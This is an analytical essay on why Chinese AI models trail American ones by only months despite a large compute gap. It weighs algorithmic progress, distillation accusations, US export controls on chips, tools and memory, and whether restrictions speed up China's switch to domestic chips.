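The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, although the United States has several times as much compute as China. The compute behind leading models grows so fast that a developer with a tenth as much is only about a year and a half behind, and better algorithms probably shorten that to well under a year. Much of the difference can therefore be explained without concluding, as some supporters of the scale theory do, that clever engineering has made up for the missing chips, or, as some supporters of the dependence theory do, that Chinese developers must be copying. Distillation may account for much of the rest.

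### How long a delay should a compute gap cause?

Suppose one country has R times as much compute as another, and both multiply their compute by g every year. After t years the follower's compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so it reaches the leader's starting level when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

t = ln R / ln g

With a compute ratio of 10 and the growth rate of 4.2 times a year that McGuire cites, the delay is 2.30 / 1.44 = 1.6 years, or about 19 months. Growth may now be slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5 times a year for leading language models, which shortens the delay to 17 months. Company spending suggests a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. A dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49 percent more performance each year. If the compute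 these companies get per dollar improves at the same rate, their total compute grows by a factor of 4.5 to 6 a year.

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level, because they find better training methods and prepare better data. If the compute required falls by a factor of a every year, and everyone learns of each improvement at once, the delay becomes

t = ln R / ln(g × a)

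With g = 4.2 and a = 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 12.6 a year and the delay is about 11 months.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The value of a is the least certain number in this calculation. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The value is hard to estimate because companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend on them for long.

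*The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from what companies charge for a given level of benchmark performance, which has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware leaves a gain of about 3 times a year, though this describes the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about 6. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. It follows only the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

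The table shows the delay for each rate if training compute grows fivefold a year. The last column shows how much more a follower with a tenth of the compute would have to save to be only six months behind.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Delay at 10 to 1 | Delay at 6 to 1 | Further saving needed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 13 months | 4.5 times |
| 3 times | 10 months | 8 months | 2.6 times |
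| 6 times | 8 months | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 7 months | 5 months | 1.4 times |
| 60 times | 5 months | 4 months | None |

If algorithms become 6 to 10 times more efficient each year, the compute gap alone should cause a model gap of five to eight months, which is about the same as the results of the broader tests. If they become only 3 times more efficient each year, Chinese developers must have found another way to cut their compute needs by more than half.

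The higher estimates may already include some distillation. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. MIRI used the models trained with the least compute at each capability level, which are the most likely to have learned from stronger ones. Anyone who assumes a gain of 60 times a year and then credits distillation separately may be counting distillation twice.

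### What the formula leaves out

Some algorithmic improvements help more as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient. If most measured progress is of this kind, a developer gets it by using more compute, and waiting for better algorithms helps much less. The expected delay would then move back towards 17 months, and the small model gap would be harder to explain. But these experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, while the largest training runs now use more than 10²⁶.

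Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were doing large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to methods that make better use of small runs. This is the most interesting theoretical argument here for the scale theory, because a shortage could then change which algorithms people discover. But it is a conjecture, and the academic laboratories that already rely on small runs have not caught up with the companies.

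The formula also assumes that improvements reach all developers immediately. If Chinese developers get each one three months late, the delay at a yearly gain of 6 rises from 8 months to nearly 10. The formula also assumes that a model's quality depends only on effective compute, so it ignores differences in skill and data, and AI that speeds up AI research.

### Efficient designs

Chinese developers have built some models that use compute very efficiently. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits them with cutting the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, by about a factor of ten (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The saving on a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. DeepSeek V4 does about a quarter as much calculation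 per token as its predecessor when processing a million tokens, and efficient attention helps most on text that long.

The best-known figure for Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3, which covers only the computing time for one final training run. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real cost at about $1.6 billion, which must include far more than that run.

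Compute estimates allow a fairer comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and that OpenAI's o1, which first appeared about four months earlier, used ten times as many, though the o1 figure is a rough guess. Ordinary progress, which Epoch AI puts at 10 times a year, would account for a factor of only about 2 over four months. DeepSeek's own designs, distillation and the knowledge that o1's approach worked would have to explain the remaining factor of 5, unless the o1 estimate is wrong.

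An efficient design narrows the model gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. DeepSeek publishes its designs, so American developers can use them too, and if both sides need half as much compute, the compute ratio between them is still 10 to 1. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent new methods faster than those with a lot. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and the American ones can run more of them. American laboratories also pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

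However, a company about to begin an enormous training run has good reason to avoid an untested method, because a failure would cost so much. DeepSeek can take that risk with a smaller run, and has more need to.

### Copying published and unpublished ideas

Followers don't have to repeat all the failed experiments that came before a discovery. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1's release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which the gap between open and closed models grows when a leading laboratory makes an advance and shrinks as others work out how it was done.

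Chinese developers also learn from one another. Jin and colleagues found that when companies publish their models, outside developers soon adapt them, and the best adapted versions repeatedly match or beat the originals on standard tests. A dozen laboratories that publish their work can avoid repeating one another's experiments, which partly makes up for each having little compute.

The formula already accounts for copying because it assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at once, so copying doesn't shorten the delays in the table any further. In practice, copying is also slower and less complete than the formula assumes. A developer that learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the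 results.

### Distillation

A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers needs fewer human experts to write examples and fewer experiments to find out which examples help, because the answers show how to work through problems in mathematics or programming.

DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 94 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 72 and 97 percent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84 percent on the mathematics test but only 34 percent on GPQA-Diamond.

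Epoch AI concludes that distillation can save very large amounts of compute on a single subject, and can perhaps cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. A threefold saving would shorten the delay by ln 3 / ln(g × a) years, or three to five months if algorithmic gains are threefold to tenfold a year. That would account for everything left unexplained in the table, except in the case where algorithms don't improve.

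Unlike efficient designs, distillation favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. For the same reason, distillation alone won't take the follower past the leader. American companies can also keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. And a good reasoning model needs reinforcement learning, in which it tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. Developers have to pay for the compute this requires themselves.

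### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale, and in April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). When US officials accused Moonshot in July of using distillation for Kimi K3, researchers replied that there was no evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

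The fullest accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe bulk subscriptions that teams of developers shared, resellers known as "transfer stations" that hid where requests came from, and software that switched to another route when an American company blocked one. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling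 models*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless. It said distillation is a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry defended distillation more than it denied that the six companies had done it. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance.

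The agencies' account has at least one problem with dates. They say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on the outputs of models including GPT-5. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong.

They also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but that is hard to judge from the amount of data involved. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, if each of its 10 million alleged exchanges was about 10,000 tokens long. That is 0.3 percent of the 33 trillion tokens in a training run like DeepSeek V4's. That much text can't replace the main training run, but it could noticeably improve a model's reasoning and programming in the last stages of training, since 4 billion tokens were enough for the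 Qwen models. Large-scale distillation probably happened and probably helped, but nobody has shown publicly how many months it saved.

To the extent that it did help, the narrow model gap is evidence that Chinese developers rely on American models as well as American chips, and that they would fall somewhat further behind if American companies managed to block their access to those models.

### One large project or dozens of small ones

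In 2025, the AI Futures Project gave a different reason for expecting China to be only three to six months behind. It argued that a model's quality depends on the compute in a single project, not on the country's total. In the group's scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company would have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, and with algorithms improving sixfold a year, the formula gives a delay of only one or two months.

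China had not done this by late 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, whereas three American companies lead the field. One newcomer, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat soon became one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though a low price can raise a model's ranking as much as quality can. Dozens of developers were already sharing Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, which is partly why Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, doubted that the chips could support a leading model.

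Zhipu seems to have had help from something other than concentration. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. If Zhipu accounted for about half of that combined spending, Anthropic had at least 20 times as much compute as Zhipu, and the formula gives a delay of 9 to 11 months for algorithmic gains of 6- to 10-fold a year. CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only six months behind when it came out. Release-day figures make a developer look closer than it is on average, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

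American compute is spread out too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so the ratio between two countries' compute can differ a lot from the ratio between two developers'. Epoch AI also expects the top laboratories' share to grow much larger within a few years, which could widen the gap between leading projects even if the national ratio stayed the same.

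### Why the restrictions take time to show

Chips work for years after a company buys them, and Chinese developers kept getting foreign ones after 2022. In his RAND commentary, Heim estimated that the dies TSMC made for Huawei were equivalent to about a million H100s. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. The Chinese models of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what Chinese chips can do.

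Even when a restriction works, it changes the model gap by surprisingly little. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, strict enforcement raises the compute ratio from 7 to 12. With algorithms improving 6 times a year, this would lengthen the delay by

ln(12/7) / ln 30 ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months. Developers' release dates and small revisions to benchmark scores can move the measured gap by as much. So the steady model gap since late 2025 is only weak evidence against the dependence theory, which could be right about compute for several years before the figures showed it.

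The same arithmetic poses a problem for Anthropic's forecast that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. With algorithmic gains of 3 to 10 times a year, a 12-month lead would require a compute ratio of 15 to 50, and a 24-month lead would require more than 200. Compute alone is very unlikely to produce the longer lead. Blocking distillation, which Anthropic also wants, would help. But the forecast is most plausible if American algorithms stop spreading to China, or if AI greatly speeds up research at the companies that have the most of it.

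### What Chinese developers say about their compute

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 puts the model about three to six months behind the best models, according to the national security publication Lawfare. Lawfare also reports that a failed attempt to train V4 on Ascend chips delayed its release. This may be the same attempt that Epoch AI describes as the training of R2. A Chinese technology blogger cited by Lawfare blames V4's limitation to text on a shortage of computing power and money.

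Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that the effect of supplying China with restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". The executive didn't think importing them would slow China's move to its own chips. A cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia chips has an obvious reason to make both claims. V4's delay and its lack of image features are better evidence, because DeepSeek lost customers over them, although the explanation for the missing features is a blogger's secondhand account.

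### Experiments and users

Heim expects a compute shortage to show mainly in how many experiments a country can run and how many people its AI can serve. The delay formula shows why this could be right. With algorithms improving 6 times a year, a country with a tenth of the compute is eight months behind in the quality of its models. But if it runs the same models on equally good software, it can serve only a tenth as many users, and waiting doesn't help unless its compute grows faster than the leader's. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees, of whom the United States could have ten times as many. (The chart in the RAND commentary gives the United States 77 percent of the world's compute and China 12 percent, so by that count it would be six times as many.)

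DeepSeek fits Heim's argument well because it produced one competitive model, but late and without image features. Moonshot also fits, since it expects to release major models half as often if it loses its rented chips. ByteDance and Tencent have decided to save Nvidia chips for training, which protects their best models but limits the service they can offer.

But Heim also expected a compute shortage to leave China with fewer leading companies, and Gul finds more there than in the United States. Heim and Gul could be using different standards, since Gul includes companies that lead in one product, such as ByteDance with its Seedance video generator, and accepts that the contest for the best general model is among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even so, the shortage has not reduced China's AI industry to a few companies.

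Prices don't show an obvious shortage either. A company that can't serve all its customers would normally charge more, yet Chinese models are cheap. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that models such as GLM-5.2 handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chinese models are cheap partly because their designs are efficient and partly because most are open-weight, so a cloud company in Texas can run them on Nvidia chips and compete on price.

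Popularity abroad is a poor guide for the same reason. Within a year of their first release, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that OpenRouter handled, but some of that work may have run on American hardware. Open weights let Chinese developers win foreign users without Chinese chips, which weakens Heim's claim that the compute gap limits China's influence abroad. Open weights are much less help to a Chinese bank or hospital that has to keep its data in China, because it still needs chips there to run the model.

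## Do the restrictions speed up substitution?

The restrictions have probably sped up China's switch to its own chips, mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer foreign products. But critics of the controls tend to overstate the effect. Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022, and it now blocks American chips itself. By late 2026 the leading Chinese chipmakers also had more orders than they could fill, so extra customers helped them little.

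### How a restriction can create a rival

Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps Beijing reach the self-sufficiency it wants. Kumar (2025) adds in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the controls made chips a matter of national pride and prompted a surge of investment. He doubts that American companies would win the market back even if Washington dropped the controls.

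This backfire argument relies on a chain of effects. A Chinese cloud company that can't buy the best foreign chip orders a domestic one instead. With guaranteed sales, the chipmaker can raise money and hire engineers. Making more chips helps factory staff find the causes of defects, so costs fall. Meanwhile, the customer's programmers help improve the chip's software.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what the extra volume is worth. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a fairly constant share, say a fifth, each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose the restrictions doubled Chinese chipmakers' output. Their costs would be a fifth lower than otherwise. But if output would have grown by a factor of g every year anyway, the chipmakers would have reached the same point without the restrictions after a delay of

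t = ln 2 / ln g

years. That is about 15 months if output grows by 75 percent a year, and two years if it grows by 40 percent. Doubling demand therefore brings progress forward by a year or two. A restriction could make much more difference to a chipmaker that would otherwise have had almost no customers, since it would have had little chance to learn at all.

### What changed after 2022

The clearest change is in chipmaking tools. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market, despite state support since 2014. CSIS found that their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent. Their share was 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition tools. American toolmakers told CSIS that many of them were still selling more to China each year, but much less than they would have if Chinese factories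 weren't replacing American machines.

Some of these orders came from the government. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Hygon, which makes processors and AI chips, says the market now drives the switch more than policy does, according to 金融界's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增* (2026).

Chinese chip companies' revenues have also risen quickly.

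| Company | Main product | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | AI chips | First nine months | 9.5 billion yuan | 107% |
| Moore Threads | AI and graphics chips | First nine months | 3.3 billion yuan | 319% |
| CXMT | Memory | Third quarter | 118.7 billion yuan | 613% |

The figures for Cambricon and Moore Threads come from 第一财经's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏* (2026). Hygon grew more slowly, with nine-month revenue up 58 percent, according to Li's *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand* (2026). Sinolink Securities, cited by 金融界, puts the whole AI chip industry's revenue for the nine months at 39.2 billion yuan, up 75 percent. That total must exclude Huawei, which expects its full-year revenue from AI chips to be more than twice as large.

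The largest increase has little to do with the restrictions. Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that CXMT's chief executive attributed it to new capacity and to higher prices caused by the worldwide memory shortage.

### What would have happened anyway?

Much of China's chip funding and many of its chip companies came before the controls. The programme behind the estimated $150 billion of public funding began in 2014 and 2015. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019. Mueller points to a $47 billion state fund launched in May 2024, but he too describes it as the latest step in an old policy.

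Subsidies had not changed what customers bought. Chinese toolmakers' share barely moved for seven years, then more than doubled in about four, which is the best evidence that the controls mattered. This evidence isn't conclusive, because subsidies can take years to produce a machine worth buying, and China was also building many factories for older chips, for which its tools are most competitive. Earlier American measures also had an effect. Huawei has needed SMIC to make its advanced chips since 2020, when the United States barred it from using TSMC.

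Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the harm from the controls. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 following the controls, but they began in October, so they can't explain the whole year's decline. Lockdowns and a worldwide slump in electronics sales probably explain more of it.

Beijing also limits chip imports, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the US restrictions on substitution. In July 2026, months after Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. If Beijing would have kept Nvidia out anyway, Chinese chipmakers would have had guaranteed customers even without the US restrictions.

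However, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely until 2022. Beijing began to discourage purchases only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. The American controls therefore probably helped cause the Chinese ones. Beijing might have restricted imports eventually, once Huawei had a product good enough to protect, but it would have had less reason to accept a shortage in the meantime. The American controls most likely brought the change forward by several years.

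Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, cites industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that has reason to present American policy as futile. But if the observers are right, further restrictions would no longer speed up the switch much and selling chips to China would no longer slow it, which is also a problem for critics of the controls.

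### Huang's case and Patel's objections

Jensen Huang made the best-known case for selling chips to China in his April 2026 interview with Patel. He agreed that the United States should have the most compute and should get Nvidia's newest chips first. But he argued that if American companies gave up China, Chinese chipmakers would gain the scale of the world's second-largest computing market. Chinese developers, who contribute more open models than anyone else, would design them to run best on Huawei's chips. As those models spread to India, Africa and the Middle East, buyers there would want Chinese hardware too.

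Patel's main objection was that every additional chip helps a Chinese developer train a better model or run more copies of it. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, and was giving companies time to fix them before releasing the model more widely. Patel said companies had this time because an American company had built such a model first. Huang replied that China already had enough compute to train one, and that the way to prevent misuse was to talk to Chinese researchers and agree on limits.

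That reply assumes a country either has enough compute or doesn't. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* objects that armies and laboratories can always use more compute, and that inventing better algorithms takes compute too. Huang also overstated China's supply when he said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and had plenty of logic dies and memory. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei cards in 2025, and Huawei has since admitted that it can't meet demand. ChinaTalk thinks Huang exaggerated most about Chinese factory capacity.

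Patel also thought Huang contradicted himself by saying that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better, but that Huawei would fill the gap if Nvidia left. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. This makes his view of market share consistent, since Huawei can win all the orders Nvidia loses, but it doesn't address Patel's point about compute. If the replacement chips are slower and scarcer, Chinese developers end up with less compute than Nvidia would have sold them.

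Patel and Huang then argued about whether sales create lasting loyalty. Patel said that Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese brands now dominate both markets. Huang replied, "We are not a car," and argued that developers can't switch as easily as drivers. Patel pointed out that American laboratories already run their models on several companies' chips. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work, though large laboratories have the resources to do it.

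Huang's warning about other countries is weaker still. Patel noted that Chinese chips would have to compete abroad with Nvidia chips several process nodes ahead. Huang said that nodes matter less than people think. He said better design and software had made Nvidia's Blackwell generation 50 times as good as the previous one, though its transistors were only about 75 percent better. But Nvidia is the company with that skill, so the example suggests that it would remain competitive outside China. Huang also compared chips to telecoms equipment, saying that American policy had driven the US industry out of most of the world. But Lucent, once the leading American maker, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006 after years of falling sales, so policy was not the only cause.

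Nvidia has a commercial interest in the debate over restrictions. With shipments to China stopped, it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026) treats Huang's warnings as especially credible because Nvidia has the most to lose from a Chinese rival. But Nvidia would also gain the most from permission to sell, and the warnings are an argument for that permission. In early December Huang was still saying that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

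### Can Washington preserve reliance by selling weaker chips?

Whether the policy of selling China weaker Nvidia chips reduces Huawei's output depends on how scarce chips are. Let S be the number of chips that Chinese factories can make in a year, D the number that Chinese buyers want and M the number they import. Chinese chipmakers then sell

the smaller of S and D − M

Suppose buyers want 3 million H100-equivalents and Chinese factories can make 1 million. If buyers import 600,000 H200s, they still want 2.4 million more, so the Chinese factories still sell everything they make. Chinese chipmakers would lose sales only if imports exceeded 2 million.

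Most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that China was in this position. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an analyst at Maybank who said that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Zhang Mingxing, a Tsinghua professor whose company runs AI models on domestic chips, said that almost every chip China can make finds a user. He expects the shortage to ease only in 2028 or 2029, when new factories open, which is close to Huawei's own forecast. As a buyer, he has less reason than a chipmaker to exaggerate demand. (金融界 generated the article that quotes him with AI, but 第一财经 gives the same results for Moore Threads.)

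The claim that Chinese chipmakers sell all they can make is safer for Huawei than for its smaller rivals. At the end of September, Cambricon held inventories of 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the previous nine months and more than twice what it held at the start of the year. Moore Threads' inventories also exceeded its nine-month revenue. Some of this stock could be finished chips that nobody has bought, but inventories also include parts and half-finished chips, and chips can take months to make. Huawei's Ascend takes about eight. Cambricon had also quadrupled its advance payments to suppliers, so it may have been stockpiling memory and reserving factory time before prices rose further.

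Imports could still hurt Huawei by forcing down its prices. Its Ascend 950DT costs about $37,000 and has half the compute of an H100, so a buyer pays about $74,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's reported sales suggest that an H200, which has the same compute as an H100, costs about $24,000. If Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they liked, Huawei would have to cut its price by about two-thirds to match Nvidia's price for the same compute. That would leave Huawei less profit to spend on new designs and memory, although the state could replace some of the money.

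Allowing Nvidia sales to China is more likely to keep laboratories in the habit of using Nvidia chips than to reduce Huawei's chip output. A laboratory with enough Nvidia chips will probably train its models on them and use Huawei's Ascend chips to run the finished models, as ByteDance and Tencent planned to do. Huawei then gets less help with its training software, which is the hardest part to develop.

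In return, Chinese developers get much more compute. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip available to American buyers with the best one Nvidia could export. Permission to export the H200 cut the gap from 23.6 times to 3.5 times on the processing score that the US government uses. The gap in processing power per dollar fell from 5.2 times to 2.6 times, so the same budget buys about twice as much processing power. Exporting a weaker chip would give Chinese developers less compute, but they would also have less reason to prefer it to an Ascend.

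Beijing can also undermine the policy by choosing when to allow imports. While Chinese chips are scarce, imports give Chinese developers compute without taking many orders from Huawei. Once Chinese factories catch up and imports would start to take sales from them, Beijing can block the imports. It was already refusing most of the H200s in 2026. The policy was more plausible in 2023, when Huawei's chips were less established and Beijing still let companies buy most of what Nvidia could legally sell.

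### Controls on chips, tools and memory

The backfire argument is strongest for controls on finished chips, which give Chinese chipmakers customers without taking away anything the chipmakers need for production. Controls on tools and HBM have the opposite effect, because they can keep chipmakers from filling new orders.

The combination therefore matters more than either kind of control alone.

| | China can buy chipmaking tools and HBM | China can't buy them |
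|---|---|---|
| **China can't buy foreign AI chips** | Chinese chipmakers have customers and can expand | They have customers but struggle to supply them |
| **China can buy foreign AI chips** | They can expand but must compete for customers | They have neither advantage, but Chinese developers have plenty of compute |

For several years Washington came close to the first combination. It barred Nvidia's best chips in 2022, but Chinese factories kept buying most kinds of DUV machine, and Huawei could stockpile foreign HBM until December 2024. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that the dispute over Nvidia's sales was a distraction, since Chinese factories couldn't even maintain their current chip output without foreign tools that Washington could restrict. The Trump administration had done almost nothing about those tools, and it dropped one broader rule after Beijing restricted exports of rare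 earths. ChinaTalk added that only Nvidia and AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China, and that in the West only the toolmakers gain from selling tools.

Controls on chipmaking tools also create rivals, though so far mostly at older process nodes. Even CSIS, which expects the controls to backfire, concludes that the tool restrictions have held China at about 7 nanometres in the near term. Futurum expects American controls to stop holding back Chinese AI by 2028, but accepts that a joint cutoff of immersion DUV machines and chipmaking materials could delay this beyond 2030.

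The November 2026 rule on rented chips works like a control on finished chips. According to Kok and colleagues, data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected this supply to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, an increase of about twice Huawei's 2026 output. The rule therefore shifts far more demand to Chinese chipmakers than they can meet, and most of it will go unfilled until they get more tools and memory. The rule may still speed up substitution through software, because more developers will have to learn to train on Ascends.

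### Do export controls hold in the long run?

Del Sozzo and colleagues write that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. They cite Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution. Rivals in the United States and continental Europe built their own machines anyway, and Britain lifted the ban in the mid-nineteenth century. Mueller cites the American attempt to control cryptography in the 1990s, which the government gave up after companies and campaigners resisted.

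Spinning machines and cryptography were not hard to copy once someone understood them. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Cryptography is mathematics and software, so once one copy was published, people anywhere could reproduce it. But no engineer could rebuild an EUV machine from memory, because it has more than 100,000 parts, many from suppliers who spent decades learning to make them.

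Supercomputers provide a closer example of failure. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, which used processors designed in China. Advocates of the scale theory can fairly cite this as a case of many modest chips replacing better ones. But China's processor programme was already years old, and the supercomputer needed only about 41,000 chips, while AI developers need millions.

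From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers and smuggled in equipment, and in the 1980s a Japanese company illegally sold it machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union still stayed years behind in chips until it collapsed. Central planning caused much of this lag, so CoCom doesn't show that controls alone can keep a country behind. China has better engineers, more money and far closer ties to the world's chip industry than the Soviet Union had.

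Jet engines may be the best comparison for the machines and factories that make advanced chips. Western governments have restricted military sales to China since 1989, and Chinese fighters relied on Russian engines for decades. Chinese engineers had the basic designs but struggled with materials and with making parts precisely and reliably, which are also the reasons EUV mirrors and stacked memory are hard to make. China eventually put its own engines into its most advanced fighters, so this history supports slow substitution rather than permanent dependence.

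### Are solar panels and electric cars good comparisons?

People who expect China to dominate AI chips often point to solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese companies started behind and now make most of the world's supply. These industries show how effective a protected home market can be. From 2015 to 2019, China subsidised only electric cars with batteries from approved makers, and it left the leading Korean companies off the list. CATL, a Chinese company, became the world's largest battery maker. Beijing did this without any American restriction, which is another reason to think it would have favoured Huawei sooner or later.

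But Chinese solar companies could buy complete production lines from Europe, the United States and Japan, and sell the panels to subsidised customers in Germany. Chinese carmakers could buy foreign machinery and learn from Tesla's factory in Shanghai. China's advanced chipmakers can't buy the machines that matter most. Solar panels also compete mainly on the price of their electricity, so a slightly worse panel sells well if it is cheap. A slower AI chip can compete in the same way for inference, but the Ascend 950DT costs more for the same compute. Nvidia also improves its chips much faster than solar companies improved their panels, which leaves a follower less time to catch up.

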